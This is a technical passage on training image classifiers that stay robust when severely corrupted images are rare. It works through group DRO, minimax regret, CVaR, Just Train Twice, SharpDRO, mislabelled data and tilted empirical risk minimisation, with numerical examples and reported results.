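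At severity 5, the networks trained on severe snow still had a calibration error of about 20 per cent. With 76 per cent accuracy, that would mean an average confidence of about 96 per cent if they were overconfident throughout. The best possible predictor may often be wrong, but it is perfectly calibrated because its confidence is P(y | x). Poor calibration therefore always indicates avoidable loss, which accuracy alone can't show, even on images whose labels can't be recovered.

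### Simulated corruption as extra data

A program that can reproduce the corruption can fix scarcity by generating more severely corrupted examples. Applying level-5 noise to the about 1,839 clean frog images in the Poisson mixture produces the same number of new severely corrupted images with correct labels. If the program draws fresh noise on every pass, the network rarely trains on the same noisy image twice. Simulation doesn't restore information lost from the test images, so it reduces only the excess error.

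Adding corrupted images to training can reduce accuracy on other images. In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) applied a chosen corruption to a random half of the images in every training batch. This made the networks more robust to that corruption but sometimes less accurate on clean images and on other corruptions. On CIFAR-100, training with zoom blur gave the best average result over all corruptions but reduced accuracy on clean images and on images with altered brightness.

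Simulation works best where the physics is simple, as with shot noise. Snow is harder to simulate because it piles up on objects, sticks to the lens and changes how people drive and dress. A model trained on unlimited simulated snow approaches the best predictor for simulated snow, but the mismatch between simulated and real snow causes excess error on real images, which more simulated images of the same kind won't remove. In the example with 25 per cent irreducible error, a mismatch that adds 4 points would leave the error at 29 per cent however many images the program generated.

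Training on the wrong kind of simulated damage can be worse than training on none. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also tested AugMix, a popular method that mixes several handcrafted image transformations. On severity-5 rain, it reached 29.7 per cent accuracy, 28 percentage points below the network trained only on clean images. They left out AugMix's consistency loss, so this result may understate what the method can do. Trinh and colleagues cite a related finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, who in 2021 assembled ten new corruptions on which networks trained with such methods still performed poorly. Mintun and colleagues think the methods had succeeded earlier because the training transformations resembled the benchmark's corruptions.

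Simulated weather changed the validation score only slightly in Xu and colleagues' work on street scenes, where real degraded images were already available. They added artificial blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare to clean training images, at three strengths. The score was 65.7 per cent without this simulated damage. Damaging each clean image with a probability of one half raised it to 66.4, and damaging every clean image lowered it to 64.5.

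They attribute the drop to a mismatch between artificial and real weather. Another possible explanation is that damaging every clean image leaves none to train on, and the earlier comparison suggests that clean images are useful. The gain of 0.7 points is also uncertain. In another table, they attribute exactly the same rise, from 65.7 to 66.4, to small adapter modules in the network's later stages, and both versions scored 59.9 on the separate test scenes. They also chose the mix of weather types to match their frequencies in the test set, which someone preparing for unknown weather couldn't do.

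### Calibration terms and regret

Lost information is a problem for methods that minimise the worst loss. If the level-5 loss is high mainly because the images no longer determine their labels, group DRO will concentrate on level 5 but improve very little there. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group of images taken with bad cameras. Plain DRO effectively trains for that group alone, so it does slightly better on the bad images and much worse on all the others.

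Their remedy is to subtract a *calibration term* $r_k$ from the loss of each group k:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{k}\;\big\{\,C_k(w)-r_k\,\big\},\qquad r_k=\min_{w'} C_k(w')$$

The allowances $r_k$ are the same ones that appeared earlier in the link between average-loss training and DRO. They are unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence. If $r_k$ is set to the lowest loss attainable on group k alone, the objective measures how much each group's loss rises because it shares a model with the others.

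To see the effect in the one-parameter example, let the clean loss be w² as before and the severe loss be (w − 1)² + b, where no choice of w can remove b. Plain DRO sets the two losses equal, which gives w = (1 + b)/2 if b is at most 1.

| Unavoidable severe loss b | Plain DRO's w | Clean loss | Severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

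As b grows, plain DRO loses more accuracy on clean images because it optimizes for a loss that it can't reduce. When b is 1 or more, the clean images have no effect on the solution. With calibration terms, b cancels, so the solution stays at w = 0.5 for every value of b.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) develops the same idea under another name. A model's *regret* on a distribution is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the chosen class achieves there. *Minimax regret* training minimises the largest regret over a set of distributions. Regret differs slightly from excess loss over the best possible predictor because it compares the model only with others in its class.

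They illustrate the difference from DRO with two sources of numbers and the squared loss. One source always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even predicting its true mean, 0.5, gives a loss of 0.25. The only candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss, constant source | Loss, random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
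| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6 because its worst loss, which is on the random source, is 0.03 lower, but this choice raises the loss on the constant source by 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3.

Minimax regret isn't always the better choice, as a counterexample from Agarwal and Zhang shows. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. The second looks clearly preferable. But a third model has zero loss on the first distribution, so the first two models each have a regret of about 0.5 there, and minimax regret selects the first because its regret is slightly lower. A model that does very well on one severity level and badly on another could distort the choice in the same way.

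Computing the regret requires a separate model for each group, to find the best attainable loss. With six severity levels this is affordable, but with fifteen corruptions at five levels it means 75 extra models. Hastings and colleagues avoid the separate models by replacing the worst loss with the worst value of

$$\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,(Y-h(X))\,f(X)-f(X)^2\,\big]$$

Here f is a second function used to detect systematic errors in h. Random variation in Y averages to zero for each X, so fitting it doesn't increase the expression. If f can take any form, the best choice is $h_0 - h$, and the expression equals the mean squared distance between the model $h$ and the best predictor $h_0$. On the CelebA faces, the method took less computing time than minimax regret and performed comparably.

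Scarcity makes all of this harder at level 5. Agarwal and Zhang's general guarantee on the regret has an error term proportional to B/√n, where n is the number of training examples and B is the largest factor by which a test distribution can over-represent an example. For a test on level 5 alone, B is about 330. With 40,000 training images, B/√n is about 1.6, which is no guarantee at all for a loss that runs from 0 to 1. (For the squared loss and a convex class of models, the term improves to B/n, or about 0.008 before constants.)

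The calibration term is also hard to estimate from 146 images. An overparameterised network can fit the training images almost perfectly, so the lowest training loss is close to zero at every level. Subtracting it has almost no effect, and minimax regret reduces to group DRO. If the loss is measured on held-out severe images instead, a network trained only on the 146 severe images would probably do worse than one also trained on clean images. The term would then be too large, and training would give level 5 too little weight.

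Słowik and Bottou mention another adjustment, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, that adds an allowance to the loss of groups with few examples. This increases the influence of small groups, whereas subtracting the best attainable loss reduces the influence of hard ones. Level 5 is both small and hard, so the two corrections oppose each other there, and their net effect depends on how much of its error is irreducible.

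## What reweighting the severe subset changes

Reweighting tests the explanations so far. If ERM fits the severe training images badly because they barely count in the average, giving them more weight should raise accuracy on new severe images, though it would probably lower accuracy on clean ones. If the network already fits them but doesn't generalise, more weight should do little unless something also stops the network from fitting them so closely. Reweighting can't recover information that the corruption has removed.

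### Balanced sampling

When the severity levels are known, the simplest repair is to pick a level at random, each with probability 1/6, and then pick an image from that level. On average this has the same effect as ERM with a weight on each image of

$$w_s = \frac{1}{6\,p_s}$$

In the Poisson mixture, the weight is about 45 for a level-5 image and 0.45 for a clean one. The training set of 40,000 images has 146 at level 5, so the network trains on each of these about 46 times per pass, or about 9,000 times in 200 passes.

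Balanced sampling gives steadier updates than weighting. With weighting, most batches contain no level-5 image, and when one appears, its weight of 45 changes the parameters abruptly. Balanced sampling puts about 17 level-5 images in every batch of 100, but it draws them repeatedly from the same 146 images.

Another way to balance the levels is to discard images until every level has 146. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that this would have a more lasting effect than weights, but it leaves only 876 of the 40,000 images. Most of what a network uses to recognise a noisy image of a frog seems to come from cleaner images of frogs, so for corruption, discarding them seems likely to do more harm than good.

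In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing groups by discarding or reweighting examples was competitive with more elaborate methods, including group DRO, on data sets such as Waterbirds and CelebA. Balancing trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. This is a problem for severe corruption because the validation set that Huang and colleagues' code sets aside on CIFAR has only about 37 level-5 images, too few to detect an improvement of a few points.

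### Group DRO, step by step

Balanced sampling fixes the weights in advance, whereas group DRO changes them during training to bring down the largest group loss.

Switching abruptly to whichever group is worst at each step would make training erratic, so the usual algorithm shifts the weights gradually. It gives each group s a weight $q_s$, equal for all groups at the start, and repeats two updates:

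$$q_s \leftarrow \frac{q_s\,e^{\eta L_s(\theta)}}{\sum_{k} q_k\,e^{\eta L_k(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \sum_s q_s\,\nabla L_s(\theta)$$

η is the step size for the weights and γ is the step size for the parameters. $L_s$ is the mean loss within the group, so it does not scale with the group's size.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.1 and 1.1, and η = 0.5. The update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.05} = 1.05$ and $e^{0.55} = 1.73$, giving 0.526 and 0.867. Dividing by their sum, 1.392, gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. In the parameter step that follows, the harder group's gradient counts 1.65 times as much as the easier group's.

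Only the difference between the losses matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the new weights unchanged. If the difference stayed at 1 for ten steps, the harder group would have 99 per cent of the weight. Usually the difference shrinks, because training on the harder group lowers its loss. The weights stop changing when the losses are equal.

Group DRO has the same limitation as fixed weights when the network is overparameterised. Once every group's loss is close to zero, the multipliers are all close to 1.

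### Regularised group DRO

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the regularisation that made ERM worse on the rare image groups made group DRO much better. These are the test accuracies:

| Data set | Regularisation | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
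| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Comparing the two methods row by row exaggerates group DRO's advantage, because regularisation badly hurt ERM on the two image tasks. A fairer comparison uses the best version of ERM on each data set, which reached 60.0, 41.1 and 66.0 per cent on the worst group. Group DRO with early stopping still beats these figures by 26, 47 and 12 points. The loss in average accuracy can be small. With the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO is only 0.7 points below standard ERM.

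Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network classifies 35.7 per cent of the worst group's training images correctly, and the group DRO network 97.5 per cent. Neither network can fit every training image, so the objective determines which ones are misclassified. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's training accuracy mostly carries over to the test set.

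The "strong" penalty coefficients were 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, far above the default of 0.0001. Larger penalties did not help BERT, the text network, which improved only with early stopping.

### CVaR when the levels are unknown

Outside a benchmark, nobody has usually recorded how damaged each image is. The methods for this case have to use something they can observe, most often the loss. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples, and it has a convenient formula:

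$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{t}\Big\{\,t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;\ell_i(\theta)-t\big)\Big\}$$

The threshold t separates the worst examples from the rest. For losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 2.0 with α = 0.4, the worst two average 1.3. With t = 0.6, the formula also gives 0.6 + 1.4/(0.4 × 5) = 1.3. When we minimise CVaR over the parameters, losses below the threshold have no influence, and each loss above it has 1/α times its usual influence.

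CVaR bounds the mean loss even of groups that nobody has identified, provided they are large enough. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its mean loss can't exceed the CVaR, because the CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction α. To cover level 5 in the Poisson mixture, α would have to be about 0.0037 or less. That is 146 images out of 40,000, or less than one image in a batch of 100, so each training step would depend only on the worst image in the batch.

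An image that the classifier misclassifies probably isn't severely corrupted. For the ERM classifier on ImageNet30 with Gaussian noise, about two thirds of the errors on the Poisson mixture are on images at levels 0 and 1, and 0.8 per cent are at level 5. Severe images are harder on average, but mild ones are so much more common that they account for most of the errors.

### Why CVaR cannot improve the error rate directly

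There is a more basic limit. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, considered the *zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier has an error rate e. If e is at least α, the worst fraction α of the examples are all errors, and their average loss is 1. If e is smaller than α, the worst fraction contains all the errors and some correct answers, and the average is e/α. In short,

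$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{e}{\alpha}\Big)$$

CVaR never falls as the error rate e rises, so a classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. With α = 0.0037, error rates of 15.6 per cent and 5 per cent both give a CVaR of exactly 1.

The proof applies only to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image. Zhai and colleagues avoid this limit by using randomised classifiers. If three classifiers are each wrong on a different third of the images, any one of them has a CVaR of 1 at α = 1/3. Choosing among them at random for each prediction gives every image an expected loss of 1/3, so the CVaR drops to 1/3 while the average error stays the same.

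Networks train on log loss, for which CVaR and the average have different minima, so CVaR training can produce a different classifier, perhaps a better one. But if the goal is accuracy, a lower CVaR would not be the reason it is better. Group DRO avoids this problem because the error rate at level 5 isn't determined by the overall error rate, which is a large part of why knowing the severity levels is useful.

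### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) also relies on the model's mistakes. It trains a network by ERM for a limited time, collects the training examples that the network gets wrong, and then trains a second network with those examples weighted more heavily. Across four tasks with misleading cues, it closed on average 75 per cent of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. (It does need some group labels, on a validation set, to choose its settings.)

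How much the method helps a group depends on how many of the collected mistakes come from that group. Let $e_s$ be the first network's error rate at level s and E its average error rate. If we weight the mistakes very heavily, the share of level s in the second training run approaches

$$\frac{p_s\,e_s}{E}$$

With the strong L2 penalty, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network misclassified 2.4 per cent of the Waterbirds training images overall and 64.3 per cent of those in the worst group. If the worst group is the 56 waterbirds on land, it accounts for about 36 of the roughly 115 mistakes, or 31 per cent, though it makes up only 1.2 per cent of the images. The mistakes are therefore a very good guide to which images belong to the group.

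The same calculation gives a much smaller gain for severe noise. If the ImageNet30 test errors stand in for the first network's mistakes, the share of level 5 rises only from 0.37 to about 0.8 per cent. Upweighting mistakes does little to correct this kind of scarcity. The error rate at level 5 is about twice the average, so no weight on the mistakes can raise its share by much more than a factor of two.

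### SharpDRO and the comparison at level 5

Huang and colleagues proposed SharpDRO, which adds a penalty on sharpness to group DRO. Write $L_Q$ for the loss on the worst level. The objective is this loss plus its sharpness within a radius ρ:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{L_Q(\theta) + \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\big[L_Q(\theta+\epsilon)-L_Q(\theta)\big]\Big\}$$

The two copies of $L_Q(\theta)$ cancel, so the objective amounts to the worst level's loss at the worst nearby setting of the parameters.

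The paper also describes a version for images whose corruption level is unknown. It measures how far the network's confidence in its top answer drops when the parameters shift by ε, and weights each image in proportion to that drop. If the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.94 on one image and from 0.70 to 0.55 on another, the second gets fifteen times the weight. In the paper's plot, more severely corrupted images tend to have larger drops, though the levels overlap considerably.

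The table gives their test accuracies at level 5, in per cent. Just Train Twice and the last column didn't use the severity levels.

| Data set and corruption | ERM | Group DRO | SharpDRO | Just Train Twice | SharpDRO, levels unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 78.8 | 78.2 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 81.4 | 82.1 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 50.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 54.1 |
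| CIFAR-100, JPEG | 50.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 | 51.9 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet30, Gaussian noise | 65.3 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet30, JPEG | 78.2 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 82.5 |

Group DRO scores between 0.6 points below ERM and 2.5 points above it, with an average gain of 0.8. Just Train Twice ranges from 2.6 points below ERM to 1.3 above. Differences this small may be mostly noise between training runs. SharpDRO beats ERM in all six settings, by 3.1 to 5.9 points.

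Huang and colleagues also tested *risk extrapolation* (REx), the closest method in their experiments to balanced sampling. Their version sums the losses of all the levels with equal weight and adds a penalty on the variance between them. It gained between 0 and 1.7 points at level 5, so treating the levels equally evidently doesn't help this network much.

The small gains from group DRO suggest that lack of weight was not the main problem, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because Huang and colleagues used weight decay close to the default that let Sagawa and colleagues' networks fit every training example. At that default, group DRO didn't help on CelebA either, but with stronger weight decay it gained more than 45 points. Running group DRO with strong regularisation on the Poisson mixture would be a much better test, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

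### A gain at every level

A method that only moved influence from the clean images to the severe ones should pay for its gains at level 5 with losses at level 0. Averaged over the same six settings, the changes from ERM in percentage points are:

| Severity level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| SharpDRO | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

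Group DRO shows the expected trade-off, but it is small. SharpDRO, by contrast, improves on ERM at every severity level, including clean images, in all six settings. ERM is meant to optimise the average over the training mixture, but when the levels are weighted by their share of that mixture, SharpDRO's average accuracy is about 2 points higher than ERM's. Level 5 contributes only about a hundredth of a point to that gain.

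A good part of the gain must come from better generalisation overall. The clearest evidence is from CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, where the largest improvement is 8.0 points at level 2, which has thousands of training images, compared with 3.6 points at level 5. With JPEG compression, the gains are more concentrated in the damaged images. On CIFAR-10, SharpDRO removes 17 per cent of ERM's errors at level 5 and only 2 per cent of those on clean images.

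Flattening the loss alone does not help the severe images. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on all the data reached only 75.4 per cent accuracy at level 5, compared with 78.8 for ERM and 84.7 for SharpDRO. SAM beat ERM at levels 0 to 2, which make up 92 per cent of the training set, but was 3 to 4 points worse at levels 3 to 5. Group DRO, which reweights without flattening, reached 78.2 at level 5, also below ERM. These results suggest that reweighting and flattening help the severe images only when combined.

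The size of ρ, the radius within which SharpDRO flattens the loss, also affects the balance between corruption levels. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 2 and found that a larger radius improved results on severely corrupted images but worsened them on mildly corrupted ones. They argue that rare, difficult images need a wider neighbourhood, which is too wide for easy ones.

The SharpDRO paper proves that training converges to a stationary point of the worst level's loss, but the proof doesn't cover performance on new images. It also assumes that ρ is at most the learning rate divided by 2l, where l bounds how fast the gradient can change. The paper sets ρ to 0.05 and the learning rate to 0.03, so l would have to be at most 0.3, which would make the loss unusually flat for a neural network.

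### What the SharpDRO code computes

Holland and Hamada read the published code and found that it does not minimise the objective in the paper. It computes two gradients at each step and adds them together:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\gamma\,(\hat{G}+\tilde{G}),\qquad \tilde{G}=\sum_s q_s\,\nabla L_s\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\hat{G}}{\lVert\hat{G}\rVert}\right)$$

The first gradient, $\hat{G}$, is the ordinary gradient of the average loss, as in ERM. The second is a group DRO gradient with the usual exponential weights, computed after shifting the parameters. (Huang and colleagues mention the added gradient in their supplement.) The shift follows $\hat{G}$, the direction that raises the average loss fastest, and clean and mildly damaged images largely determine that direction. The code never computes the direction in which the loss on level 5 is sharpest.

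Half of the training signal is therefore plain ERM. While the weights are equal, level 5 has a combined share of (0.0037 + 0.1667)/2, or 8.5 per cent, and clean images have 26.7 per cent. If all the weight moved to level 5, clean images would still have 18.4 per cent. SharpDRO keeps training on clean images even in this extreme case, which helps explain why it doesn't lose accuracy on them.

This also makes the comparison with group DRO harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues present group DRO as SharpDRO without the sharpness penalty, but setting ρ to zero in the code leaves the sum of the ERM and group DRO gradients. The 6.5-point gap between SharpDRO and group DRO on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise could therefore come from the sharpness penalty, the added ERM gradient, or both. Training with ρ = 0 and everything else unchanged would separate the two effects.

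The version for unknown levels is harder to check because Holland and Hamada could not find it in the published code and say it isn't clear how Huang and colleagues implemented it. In five of the six settings, this version's level-5 accuracy is higher than the standard version's or at most half a point lower. Either the drop in confidence substitutes remarkably well for the severity labels, or the labels contribute little to SharpDRO's success.

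### Penalising scattered losses

Holland and Hamada propose an alternative that doesn't use severity levels. It first transforms each loss as in CVaR, with α = 0.5, so that losses above the median count double and those below it are set equal to the median. It then penalises the distance of each transformed loss from a fixed threshold c:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sqrt{(\tilde{\ell}_i(\theta)-c)^2+1}-1\Big)$$

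Here $\tilde{\ell}_i$ is the transformed loss. If the median is 0.05, an image with a loss of 1.05 has a transformed loss of 0.05 + 2 × 1 = 2.05. With c = 0.05, the slope of the penalty at that point is 0.89, so training lowers the loss. When the transformed loss is below c, the slope is negative, so training raises the loss. The network therefore can't drive all its training losses to zero, which should limit how closely it fits any one image. The slope never exceeds 1, so a single image with a very high loss can't dominate training.

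The reasoning is that if all losses are close to one value, the average losses of the severity levels must also be close together. The method needs one gradient per step, half as many as SharpDRO or SAM.

They repeated the original experiment with Gaussian noise on all three data sets, three runs per method, and plotted the balanced accuracy. On the wide network, their method clearly beat ERM once training had gone on long enough, and it was competitive with SharpDRO. They tried thresholds from 0.0125 to 0.4, and the choice made little difference. It is striking that a method emphasising the worst *half* of the images, and with no idea which are severe, should keep up with one that has every severity label. (Balanced accuracy could still hide a difference at level 5, which makes up only a sixth of it.)

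The SharpDRO experiments also varied how common each corruption level was. In one variant all six levels were equally common, and in another the Poisson mixture was reversed, so that level-5 images were plentiful and clean ones rare. The overall trends stayed the same. If SharpDRO worked mainly by compensating for the scarcity of severe images, its advantage should have shrunk or vanished once they were no longer scarce. The unchanged trends are the best evidence that SharpDRO is mostly a good regulariser.

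The results depend much more on the network. When Holland and Hamada replaced the wide network with a small one with two convolutional layers, every alternative fell below ERM in balanced accuracy on all three data sets. SharpDRO fell furthest and had a large gap between training and test loss. They suggest that the small network's losses overlap so much between levels that the "worst" level at any step is close to arbitrary. SharpDRO may be emphasising images that are too damaged or peculiar for a weak model to learn anything general from.

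This result is a warning about small models, but the network tested is very weak. Its plotted balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranges from roughly 12 to 20 per cent, whereas ERM with the wide network reaches about 59 per cent in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A network that misclassifies more than four in five images has problems that reweighting severity levels was not designed to solve.

### Groups whose losses are not comparable

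Group DRO assumes that the group with the highest loss is the one the model performs worst on, but this can fail in speech recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2026) trains recognisers for several languages at once, with each language as a group. The training loss is *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), a standard loss for matching a recording to its transcript when nobody has marked which sound belongs to which letter. This loss grows with the length of the recording and varies with the language and the acoustics. A language with long recordings can therefore have a higher loss than another without being transcribed any worse, and group DRO then keeps increasing its weight unnecessarily.

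CTC-DRO modifies group DRO by building batches of similar total length, which makes the losses easier to compare, and by smoothing the weight update so that a group with a persistently high loss can't dominate training. On five sets of languages, it reduced the error rate of the worst language by up to 47.1 per cent and the average error rate by up to 32.9 per cent, both in relative terms. The improvement in the average as well as the worst case suggests that much of the reweighting in ordinary group DRO didn't help.

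Severity levels don't have the problem of length, since every image has one label and the same loss function, but the lowest achievable loss differs between levels. If half the images at level 5 could equally well show either of two animals, no model's mean loss there can fall below about 0.35 on new images. Suppose the level-5 loss stays 0.35 above the clean loss. With the step size of 0.5 from the earlier example, the exponential update multiplies the ratio of the level-5 weight to the clean weight by about 1.2 at every step, and by about a thousand after forty steps. Training would then focus almost entirely on level 5, even if the model could no longer improve there.

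An overparameterised network may avoid this problem by memorising the labels, which drives its training loss at level 5 to zero and lets the weights settle. A small or strongly regularised network can't do that. Group DRO needed strong regularisation to work on Waterbirds and CelebA, so an unreachable loss can do the most harm in the same setting where reweighting can help most. A smoothed update like CTC-DRO's would limit the damage without requiring an estimate of the best attainable loss, which is hard to get from 146 images.

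## When high-loss examples are mislabelled

Group DRO, CVaR and Just Train Twice give extra weight to examples or groups with high loss, on the assumption that the model should learn from them. This assumption mostly holds in benchmarks made by corrupting correctly labelled photographs. Real datasets also contain wrong labels and meaningless records, such as a black frame from a covered lens. These produce high losses too, but learning them makes the model worse.

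### Two photographs with the same loss

Suppose a training set contains a very noisy photograph of a frog, correctly labelled "frog", and a sharp photograph of a frog, mislabelled "toad". If a classifier gives each label a probability of 0.01, both examples have a loss of 4.6 and a gradient of magnitude 0.99 with respect to the labelled class's score. The noisy photograph should get more weight and the mislabelled one less, but a rule that computes weights from the loss alone gives them the same weight, so at least one weight is wrong.

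Wrong labels may also be far more common than severe corruption. *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2019) cites a range of 1 to 10 per cent for the share of outliers in routine data sets. In 40,000 images, that would be 400 to 4,000, compared with 146 level-5 images in the Poisson mixture. The ERM classifier for CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise gets about a fifth of new level-5 images wrong. If it got the same share of its level-5 training images wrong, about 31 of those images would have high losses, and wrong labels would outnumber them by more than ten to one.

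*Alleviating Noisy-label Effects in Image Classification via Probability Transition Matrix* (2021) reports nearly equal losses for hard images and mislabelled ones, about 1.5 for both on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 for both on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images. *Tripartite* (2022), by contrast, reports the highest losses for easy images with wrong labels, lower losses for hard images, and the lowest for easy images with correct labels. But the hard images include some mislabelled as a similar class, so a noisy image of a frog labelled "toad" is still difficult to separate from one labelled "frog".

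The loss becomes even less informative late in training. An overparameterised network eventually fits the wrong labels too, so mislabelled and correctly labelled examples both have losses close to zero.

### One extreme record under squared loss

ERM can also fail by letting a few examples influence the model too much. Suppose 99 records have the value 0 and one has the value 1,000 because somebody misplaced a decimal point. The number w that minimises the average squared loss is the mean, which is 10. At w = 10, the squared loss on each good record has a slope of 20, and the bad record's slope of −1,980 cancels the total from all 99.

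Moving from w = 0 to w = 10 lowers the average loss by 1 per cent, from 10,000 to 9,900. To achieve this reduction, ERM makes 99 perfect predictions wrong by 10 and still leaves the remaining one wrong by 990.

The same arithmetic explains why ERM neglects a rare subset and why a false record can spoil its fit. Squared loss depends on how far a record is from the prediction, whether or not the record is correct. In the earlier example, the best w was 0 for the clean images and 1 for the severely corrupted 1 per cent, and ERM chose 0.01. In both cases, the solution moves one hundredth of the way towards the rare value. If valid images are at a distance of 1, that is a move of 0.01, which barely helps them. If a false record is at a distance of 1,000, the move is 10, which is enough to spoil the fit for everything else.

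The gradient of absolute loss, |w − x|, has the same size however far w is from x, so the 99 good records outweigh the bad one and the solution is the median, 0. Absolute loss would also give w = 0 in the earlier example, where the rare records are valid, and so would ignore the severe images completely.

The logarithmic loss limits each example's pull on a score to 1, so a single wrong label can't dominate a classifier the way the value of 1,000 dominates the mean, but several similar errors can. Osama and colleagues trained logistic regression on 100 points, about 5 per cent of which were corrupted points in a tight cluster, all with the same label. ERM's boundary shifted towards the cluster. The boundary from their method, which gives each example a weight that falls exponentially with its loss, moved only slightly. The method needs an upper bound on the corrupted fraction, and 30 per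 cent worked here.

### Tilting the average

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put both treatments of high losses into one formula:

$$\tilde{R}(t;\theta)=\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\,t\,\ell_i(\theta)}\right)$$

The parameter t is called the *tilt*. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain average, so t = 0 gives ERM. As t grows, the formula approaches the largest loss, and as t becomes very negative, it approaches the smallest. The gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with weights

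$$w_i=\frac{e^{\,t\,\ell_i(\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{\,t\,\ell_j(\theta)}}$$

A positive tilt therefore magnifies high losses and a negative one suppresses them. For five examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 2.0, the weights are:

| Tilt t | Each loss of 0.1 | Loss of 0.2 | Loss of 0.6 | Loss of 2.0 | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 31% | 26% | 11% | 0.7% | 0.32 |
| 0 (ERM) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
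| 1 | 9% | 10% | 14% | 58% | 0.93 |

In the example with the misplaced decimal point, the losses are so large that a tiny tilt is enough. With t = −0.001, the best solution is 0, as if the bad record did not exist. With t = 0.001, it is about 498, close to the value of 500 that minimises the largest loss. A worst-case objective thus does far more harm here than ERM, which stopped at 10. (A negative tilt also makes the objective non-convex. Training that starts near 1,000 would stay there and ignore the 99 good records.)

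Li, Beirami and colleagues tested a tilt of −2 on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels. The last column shows the results of ERM with every mislabelled image removed, which isn't possible in practice.

| Share of images with label noise | ERM | Tilt of −2 | ERM without the mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| 40% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 28.4% | 45.5% | 79.2% |

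The gain is modest at 20 per cent, where another robust loss did slightly better, and large at 80 per cent. In the workshop version of the paper, Li, Beirami and colleagues used a tilt of +50 to separate handwritten fours from nines when one digit made up as much as 99.5 per cent of the training set. This tilt matched or beat methods designed for rare classes. The two experiments need tilts of opposite sign, and the formula doesn't determine which sign to use. The researchers knew because they had added the wrong labels to one data set and made one digit rare in the other.

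Li, Beirami and colleagues prove that, for generalised linear models, increasing a positive tilt never raises the largest training loss and never lowers the average. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) studies negative tilt and bounds the gap between training and expected risk, even when individual losses have no upper limit. If the losses have a finite second moment, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

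When the severity levels are known, one objective can use both signs. Li, Beirami and colleagues apply a tilt τ within each group and a tilt t across groups. With severity levels as the groups, this is

$$\tilde{J}(t,\tau;\theta)=\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\sum_s p_s\,e^{\,t\,\tilde{R}_s(\tau;\theta)}\right)$$

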